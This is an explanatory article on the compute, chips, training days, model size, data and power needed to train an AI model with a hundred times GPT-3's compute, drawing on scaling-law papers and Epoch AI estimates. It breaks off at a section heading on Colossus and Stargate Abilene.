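# Training an AI Model with a Hundred Times More Compute: What It Takes and How Long

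## What a hundredfold increase in training compute means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators increasingly use it to identify models of potential concern, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes, and developers have long increased it to make models more capable. Each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT language models used around a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.

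A run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's takes about 3e25 operations (3 followed by 25 zeros). Such runs are no longer rare. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 1e25. Most developers don't disclose the details, but Meta published a long account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which took slightly more than 3e25 operations.

### The parts of a training run

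A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each training step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training software compares these with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The loss is the average prediction error. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Many papers write "FLOPs" for both, so a figure in FLOPs may be either a total number of operations or a speed.

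Developers divide training into two stages. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the larger stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens, followed by six rounds of post-training in which Meta tuned the model on example answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers was better.

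The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for the operations neural networks need. One is Nvidia's H100, and analysts now often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Meta put eight H100s in each server and joined about 3,000 servers into a cluster, a group of machines on a shared network that can work on one job. The Llama run used up to 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 chips. It was synchronous, meaning every chip had to finish its share of a step and the chips had to combine their results before the next step could begin. One broken chip can therefore force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip can delay thousands of others.

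Two ratios describe how much of a cluster's computing capacity a training run uses. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the useful arithmetic the run does per second as a share of its chips' theoretical peak (*CCL-Bench 1.0*, 2026). Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. Meta reached an MFU of 38 to 43% and an effective training time above 90%. Multiplying the two shows that its chips did a little over a third of the arithmetic that their specifications would allow in the same number of days.

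### GPT-3 as the yardstick

GPT-3 is a good unit of measurement because OpenAI published both its training compute and the calculation behind it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training a model of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and gives the total as 3.14e23 FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need ten years to do that much. The figure leaves out the model's attention operation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

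| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 1e21 | about 1/300 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-3 | 3.14e23 | 1 | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 2e25 | about 70 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | about 120 | Disclosed by Meta |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 | about 1,600 | Outside estimate |

The three estimates differ in quality. The GPT-2 figure is derived from a comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, which equates 1e27 FLOP with a million repetitions of GPT-2's training. It is accurate only to an order of magnitude. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and the length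 of the run, and labels the figure "low-precision". The hardware details are also second-hand. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that point to about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The estimate of its compute is based on what outsiders know about the previous model, Grok 3, and on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". When a developer reveals almost nothing, analysts can estimate compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors of that size, analysts can still tell a tenfold difference in compute from a hundredfold one, but they can't tell whether GPT-4 took 60 or 80 times as much compute as GPT-3.

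"A hundredfold" is therefore a round number. On these figures, compute grew about 300 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a geometric mean of around 145 per step. A hundred times the compute also does not imply a hundred times the parameters, because compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has only 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on 52 times as many tokens, so it took about 120 times the compute.

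### Why the steps were so large

Developers moved in such big multiples because of the way loss responds to compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted formulas to the results. When they divided compute sensibly between model size and data, the loss L fell with training compute C according to a power law:

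L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant. If a developer multiplies compute by k, the loss becomes k^−0.050 times what it was, whatever the starting compute. Ten percent more compute lowers the loss by about half a percent. Doubling compute lowers it by 3.4%, a tenfold increase by 11% and a hundredfold increase by 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Under such a law, adding a fixed amount of compute soon makes little difference. Adding GPT-3's training compute to a run of GPT-3's size doubles the total, but adding it to a run a hundred times larger lowers the loss by only about 0.05%, too little to notice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) observes that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once. A developer who will tie up a cluster for months on a single attempt therefore also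 has reason to wait until it can be many times larger than the last.

The fall of a fifth in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute is a larger improvement than it may sound, partly because loss is a logarithm. Its exponential, called perplexity, can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of test text, the previous record for a model with no task-specific training was GPT-2's perplexity of 35.8. Brown and colleagues reported 20.5 for GPT-3. Loss fell by only about 16%, but the model went from choosing among about 36 words to choosing among about 20. They also found that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks, though GPT-3 still struggled with some, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

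The power law is a pattern in data, and nothing guarantees that it continues. GPT-3 was itself a test: Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude in compute and saw at most a slight departure from it. But Kaplan's formula cannot hold forever, since it would eventually take the loss to zero, and no model can predict natural text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted their formula to more than 400 models, allowed for this by splitting the loss into three parts:

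L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, so scaling up training reduces only the part of the loss above E. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that the slope differs between experimental settings and treats the law as a local empirical model. The percentages above are therefore best read as rough estimates, and a developer planning a run has to fit its own curve.

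GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used well under a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. Many people saw it as a disappointment, according to Transformer, but *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an analysis in tmychow's personal newsletter, found that it performed about as well as the scaling trend implied, or better. That trend came from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a short enough time for training methods to have changed little. The analysis assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, but this multiple is uncertain. Epoch AI at one point put GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, only about three times GPT-4, in which case the model did better than its compute alone would explain. Under a power law, an increase of three to ten times should bring a correspondingly smaller gain than a hundredfold increase.

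### Training compute, effective compute and compute stock

People use "more compute" to mean an increase in any of at least three quantities, and one can grow a hundredfold without another doing so.

Training compute, in the strict sense, covers only the final run that produces the finished model. It excludes earlier experiments, abandoned attempts and all later use of the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The final runs' share of the computing operations performed was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does.

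Even the strict sense does not settle which compute to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators count only pre-training, whereas Denain and Wu also count post-training. The choice used to make almost no difference, because until around September 2024 most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Post-training has grown quickly since then. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Epoch AI also notes that when a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute behind the large model should count towards the smaller one's total.

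Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with half the operations, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute of an equally large run that uses the old one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the pace of such gains from 231 language models. They added a term for time to Hoffmann's formula, so that each year of progress acts like an increase in parameters and data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

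This adjustment can be as large as the hundredfold increase itself. If a training run uses a hundred times the compute of one three years earlier, and the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, better algorithms contribute another factor of about 23, and effective compute rises about 2,300 times. The confidence interval for the halving time puts that rise between about 600 and 15,000 times, so effective compute is far less certain than the number of operations performed. The estimate covers only pre-training methods. Ho and colleagues concluded that, over the whole period they studied, growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

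Compute stock is all the computing capacity that a developer owns or rents, for every purpose. Training compute is the amount of work done to train a model. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that, as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and that xAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If every chip had been free and fully usable, that stock could have repeated the run in 17 days.

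In practice, no developer can devote all its chips to one training run, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. A developer can also make a run larger without adding chips, by training for longer or giving the run a bigger share of the chips it has. Training compute can even fall while the stock of chips grows. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In 2025 the company also released GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

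## Working out the chips, days, parameters and data needed

Two formulas give a first estimate of what a training run needs. One relates training compute to the model's number of parameters and the amount of text it is trained on, and the other converts compute into days on a given number of chips. The worked example is a run of 3.14e25 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3.

### From parameters and tokens to compute

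For a standard language model, training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Brown and colleagues count this backward pass as twice the work of the forward pass, because the software has to calculate two sets of derivatives and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. That adds 4 FLOP. For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15e23, almost exactly the published total.

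The formula, like GPT-3's published total, omits the compute used for attention, which relates each token to the others in the same passage. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller count, in which attention takes more compute as passages get longer. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds less than a tenth to the compute when passages are 8,192 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens, a length Meta used for one stage of training, attention takes about as much compute as everything else combined.

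### Choosing the size of the model

The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. By this rule, a developer with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with about 5 trillion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

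Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was far too large a model for the data. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and found which size had the lowest loss. A model with too few parameters lacks capacity, and one with too many uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text, so each budget has a best size in between. All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann's team attributed part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning rate schedule for all its runs, which made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to the length of the run.

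To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. With D = 20N, compute C is 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For 3.14e25 FLOP, that gives about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. At GPT-3's compute, the rule gives 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies each by ten.

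The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and the training method. Meta ran similar experiments on its own data, with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP, and extrapolated the results to 3.8e25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta settled on something close, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. For the slightly smaller budget of the worked example, Meta's fit implies about 350 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

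Such extrapolations are sensitive to small changes in the fitted numbers. Meta published its formula for the best number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP rather than Meta's own figure, presumably because Meta rounded the numbers for print. However, a moderate error in the ratio of tokens to parameters does little harm, because Meta found that the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its lowest point as compute budgets grow.

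Many developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text than these rules recommend. This wastes some training compute, but the finished model takes less compute to run. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter, according to *ÜberWeb* (2026).

### From compute to days

The length of a run in days is

days = C ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × effective training time × 86,400)

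where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use the same relation in reverse, to find how much useful arithmetic a cluster can deliver in a fixed period. Calculations that the software repeats to save memory keep the chips busy but do not count towards MFU.

The table applies the formula to three generations of Nvidia chips, leaving out time lost to failures. The lower rows compare each run with a baseline that uses GPT-3's training compute on 10,000 V100s, chips from GPT-3's era. The baseline would take 9.7 days at 30% MFU. The factors in each column multiply to about 100.

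| | 10,000 V100s | 25,000 A100s | 16,384 H100s | 16,384 H100s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.25e14 | 3.12e14 | 9.89e14 | 1.98e15 |
| Assumed MFU | 30% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| **Days for 3.14e25 FLOP** | **970** | **133** | **56** | **28** |
| Factor from more chips | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Factor from faster chips | 1 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Factor from lower precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
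| Factor from higher MFU | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Factor from a longer run | 100 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

If the H100 run makes progress for 90% of the elapsed time, it takes 62 days instead of 56. The formula agrees well with the actual training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8e25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s at 40% MFU. It gives 68 days before accounting for failures and 75 days at 90% effective training time, while Epoch AI puts the actual run at 72 days.

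Faster chips account for most of the increase in the H100 column, where the cluster is only 1.6 times the size of the V100 one. Another hundredfold increase would also take a much larger cluster. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) lists Nvidia's later Blackwell chips at 2.5e15 FLOP/s, about two and a half times the H100. At 40% MFU, 400,000 of them would need 91 days for 3.14e27 FLOP. That is 24 times as many chips as the 16,384 H100s, each 2.5 times as fast, running for 1.6 times as long.

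Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the rounding is coarser. The last column assumes that MFU stays at 40% when the peak doubles. In practice the gain is smaller if chips have to wait for data from memory or the network, since lower-precision arithmetic alone does not speed up those transfers.

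### Why developers don't simply train for longer

The V100 column shows that a developer could in principle get the whole hundredfold increase by training for longer. The economic objection is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a run that starts later with better ones can overtake one already under way.

When a training run has to finish on a fixed date, making it longer gives it more computing time but means starting earlier, with worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the effective compute of a run lasting L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median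 estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit would be shorter if growing training budgets also counted as a reason to wait. Epoch AI left this out because it thinks a developer can, with some engineering, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. By the same logic, a developer who could easily adopt better algorithms partway through a run would have less reason to stop at nine months.

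The example run would need about 37,000 V100s or 3,500 H100s to finish within 8.6 months. Running the 16,384 H100s for that long instead of 56 days would yield 4.7 times as much compute, so longer runs can supply only a small part of the next hundredfold increase. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

### The memory each parameter takes

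Memory sets a minimum number of chips, however long the developer is willing to wait. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 16-bit arithmetic but kept a 32-bit copy of every parameter so that rounding would not erase small changes. A common setup of this kind uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which it should change), 4 for the 32-bit copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each change.

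A model of 510 billion parameters therefore needs about 8.2 terabytes. An H100 in Meta's cluster holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 102 of them before storing any intermediate results. The 16-bit values alone, at just over 1 terabyte, would not fit in a server with eight H100s, so the developer has to divide the model itself among many chips.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more text

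Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the smaller number used for each token, called active parameters, determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Abnar and colleagues found that the formula C = 6ND remains accurate if N counts only the active parameters.

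The inactive experts add to what the model can learn while adding almost no arithmetic. For a fixed amount of compute, the best design therefore has fewer active parameters than a dense model would and trains on more tokens. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 training runs. At 1e20 FLOP, their best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. Their best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens, or 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as the dense model.

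Researchers disagree about how this difference changes with scale. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' fit, it shrinks from 6.5 times at 1e20 FLOP to 2.4 times at 1e22. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas in which it grows. At 3.14e25 FLOP, these formulas give about 7 trillion tokens for a dense model and 17 trillion for a mixture of experts that activates about 8% of its experts. The mixture of experts would then use more than five times as many tokens per active parameter. But the underlying experiments went no higher than 3e20 FLOP, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000.

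Nesov's method is more direct. He reads Abnar and colleagues' charts as showing that the best number of tokens per active parameter is 3 times the figure for a dense model when one expert in 8 is active, and 6 times when one in 32 is. Multiplying Meta's 40 tokens per parameter by these factors gives 120 and 240. These steps combine results from different datasets and very different scales, so the last two rows below are rough.

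| Design for 3.14e25 FLOP | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 510 billion | 10 trillion |
| Dense, Meta's fit | 43 | 350 billion | 15 trillion |
| One expert in 8 active | 120 | 210 billion | 25 trillion |
| One expert in 32 active | 240 | 150 billion | 35 trillion |

The sparsest design is not always the best one to build. It would have roughly 4.7 trillion parameters in total, enough to fill almost a thousand H100s at 16 bytes per parameter. Chips also have to send tokens between experts, which lowers MFU. Under Sarkar and colleagues' scaling law, predicted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the edge of the range they had tested. But when they worked out what four servers of Nvidia's B200 chips could train in five days, the model that was best by the scaling law alone could not finish in time. A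 less sparse model that made better use of the chips had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one trained within the same limits. The choice of model changes the MFU, so the two sizing formulas depend on each other.

### How much text exists

If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, the amount of text a run needs grows in proportion to the square root of compute. The next hundredfold increase, to 3.14e27 FLOP, would require about 100 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio and 350 trillion at 240 tokens per active parameter.

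In a 2024 analysis of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if only text already collected counts, or as high as 3,000 trillion if private data is included. The largest training sets known at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. Nesov notes that developers have since disclosed training sets of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

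Much of the web is of little use for training. FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, contains about 15% of the tokens originally collected for it. If the same share of the indexed web were usable, about 75 trillion tokens would remain. Copyright could reduce this further, though Epoch AI expects it to affect books and established news outlets more than most of the web.

Forecasts of when developers will run out differ accordingly. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that training sets would match the total stock of public human text in 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis put that point about five years away. Disclosed datasets are still well short of 500 trillion tokens, but the companies with the largest runs rarely disclose theirs.

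### What repeating the data costs

A developer short of text can train on the same dataset for several passes, called epochs. The standard reference is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that study as finding that up to about 4 epochs work almost as well as fresh text, that worthwhile gains continue to about 16, and that gains end at around 40. Repeating text can even work better than using more text once. In one test from the 2023 study, cited in a discussion beneath Nesov's essay, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole dataset.

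Muennighoff and colleagues described the effect by replacing the number of tokens in the scaling law with a smaller, effective number:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost as much as new tokens. Later ones add less and less, eventually almost nothing, and the effective number of tokens never exceeds U × (1 + R*). The formula doesn't account for any harm from extra epochs.

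Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that repeating text can be harmful. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and measured how much worse each did than it would have with fresh text. The damage grew faster than the number of epochs, and was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. This is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't help with new text. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds P × R × N/U to the loss, where P is a fitted constant.

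Lovelace and colleagues' formula recommends a larger model than earlier formulas do. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, Hoffmann's law, which treats repeated text as new, recommends 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The formula from 2023 led to 950 million parameters, 7 epochs and a perplexity of 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues' formula led to 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs and the best perplexity, 17.7. Beyond a certain point, then, extra compute helps more when it is used to train a larger model than when it is used for another pass through the data.

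Part of the damage comes from poor settings. Weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, discourages a model from memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. In October 2026, Baron and colleagues reported that with only 100 million unique tokens, the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues, which kept such settings fixed, made loss rise again once compute passed about 1e19 FLOP. They fitted formulas for adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to the size of the run. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. With these changes, loss fell steadily as compute increased, reaching 3.27 at 1e19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 1e20, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

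These experiments are much smaller than the worked example, which uses about 300,000 times as much compute as a run of 1e20 FLOP. They also had unusually little unique data for their model size. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters for every unique token, whereas a frontier model normally has many tokens for every parameter. In the simplest formula, the penalty is proportional to the ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U), so four epochs should do much less damage to a frontier model than to these small ones.

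### Where the supply runs out

If a design needs r tokens per active parameter, a stock of D tokens is enough for a training run of 6D²/r FLOP. Doubling the text therefore quadruples the compute it can support. The table gives the largest run each stock could support at the best ratio for the design.

| Tokens available | Dense (r = 20) | One expert in 8 active (r = 120) | One expert in 32 active (r = 240) |
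|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout's dataset) | 5e26 | 8e25 | 4e25 |
| 75 trillion (indexed web, heavily filtered) | 1.7e27 | 2.8e26 | 1.4e26 |
| 300 trillion (the same, used four times) | 2.7e28 | 4.5e27 | 2.3e27 |
| 500 trillion (whole indexed web) | 7.5e28 | 1.3e28 | 6.3e27 |

The example run of 3.14e25 FLOP is within every limit in the table, though only narrowly for the sparsest design on a dataset like Llama 4 Scout's. A run a hundred times larger, at 3.14e27, is too big for one epoch of the filtered web with any of the designs. Four epochs would be enough for the dense model and for the one with an eighth of its experts active. A further hundredfold increase, to about 3e29, would exceed every limit in the table. A developer can still train beyond these limits, but each additional FLOP reduces the loss by less.

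Images and video could add to the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. The rate of 22 is a guess at how efficient future encodings will be, and one model Epoch AI examined used 1,024 tokens per image. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language from pictures.

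The other possible source is synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and keep those that pass the tests. Where checking is unreliable, errors get into the training data, and a model trained mostly on other models' output may get worse, a problem known as model collapse.

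Synthetic data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who uses one model to write the training text for a new model with ten times its training compute. The older model would have about a third as many parameters. Generating a token normally takes 2 FLOP per parameter, but Epoch AI assumed that the older model would need ten times that, for step-by-step reasoning, to write text good enough to train the new one. For a new model with N parameters and D training tokens, generating the text would take about 2 × 10 × N/3.2 × D, or 6.3ND FLOP, which is nearly the same as the 6ND needed for training. On these assumptions, replacing all the natural text would roughly double the project's compute. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its estimates of the data supply.

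## Securing chips, power, a site and money

The 16,384 H100s in the worked example need a building, cooling and about 28 megawatts (MW) of electricity before training can begin. Obtaining these can take far longer than the 62-day run, so a developer has to start with them. The wait depends mainly on the size of the project.

### Lead times

Lead time is the time from deciding on a project to using what it produces. Epoch AI estimated lead times for projects of different sizes by working out what would delay a developer at each level of spending.

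| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
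| Building a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, enough for a run of around 1e24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the worked example. Developers also rent larger clusters. The A100s on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, for example, belonged to Microsoft. But Microsoft had to buy and install those chips, so a developer renting on this scale still has to wait for the cloud company to do that.

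Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year. Meta waited six months when it added 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. The worked example, with 16,384 chips, falls in this row of the table. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, contained over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025, or roughly $35,000 for each of its 200,000 or so chips. At that price, 16,384 chips cost about $570 million and 100,000 cost about $3.5 billion. A developer building a cluster of 100,000 chips often needs a new data centre as well.

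Chip factory capacity would delay only much larger orders. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, whereas a $300 billion investment could mean ordering tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, largely because the specialised machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new one in the United States takes two and a half to three years, and permits and preparation can add several more.

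These lead times are judgements based on a few cases, and Epoch AI chose the optimistic end of the range for the largest sites. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have taken 2 to 6 years to build, but Epoch AI expects demand from AI companies to remove some of the usual obstacles. Developers can also open a large site one building at a time. Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, and Epoch AI uses this pattern to forecast that compute will grow more slowly.

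### From the chip to the site

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. To estimate the whole site's peak power per chip, Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to include other hardware, such as network switches, and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion losses. Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak.

| | One H100 | 16,384 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.70 kW | 11 MW | 70 MW |
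| With other hardware (× 2.03) | 1.42 kW | 23 MW | 142 MW |
| With cooling and power conversion (× 1.2) | 1.71 kW | 28 MW | 171 MW |
| Average draw during training (× 0.75) | 1.28 kW | 21 MW | 128 MW |

The site needs a power supply large enough for peak demand, while average demand determines the electricity bill. The example run would use about 31 gigawatt-hours over 62 days. That would cost $2.5 million to $6 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range Epoch AI assumed for xAI.

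Meta's planning figures are close to these. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 150 MW budgeted for computing equipment. Meta calculated that the site could hold 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts each, compared with Epoch AI's 1.42 before cooling. Meta planned another 11% for cooling and other mechanical systems (300 kilowatts for every 2.7 MW of equipment), though demand sometimes exceeded the plan in summer.

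Meta actually filled the site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which it expected to train models about 1.9 times as fast on the same power. The power supply was fixed, so Meta also had to choose between running fewer chips at full power and more chips at reduced power. Lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 slows it by about 5% but frees 17% of its power for additional chips. Meta planned for 960 watts, then raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring how much power the racks used. It had to make the original plan 6 to 12 months before the chips went on general sale, with limited data from the manufacturer.

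Ardestani and colleagues regard power as a greater obstacle than the supply of chips. Electricity costs little compared with the hardware, so Meta loses more by leaving part of its power supply unused than it could save by using less electricity. Even so, up to 10% of the power capacity can sit idle because racks do not divide evenly among a building's switchboards.

Newer chips also produce more heat in less space. A rack of 72 GB200s uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry that much heat away fast enough, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips. Meta's building had no central liquid cooling, so Meta installed two cooling racks beside each rack of 36 chips.

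Another hundredfold increase in compute would need about thirty times the power. A cluster of 400,000 Blackwell chips could complete a run of 3.14e27 FLOP in 91 days. At Meta's ratio of chips to power, the cluster would need 800 to 870 MW including cooling, compared with the city of Seattle's average use of about 1,000 MW.

### Colossus and Stargate Abilene

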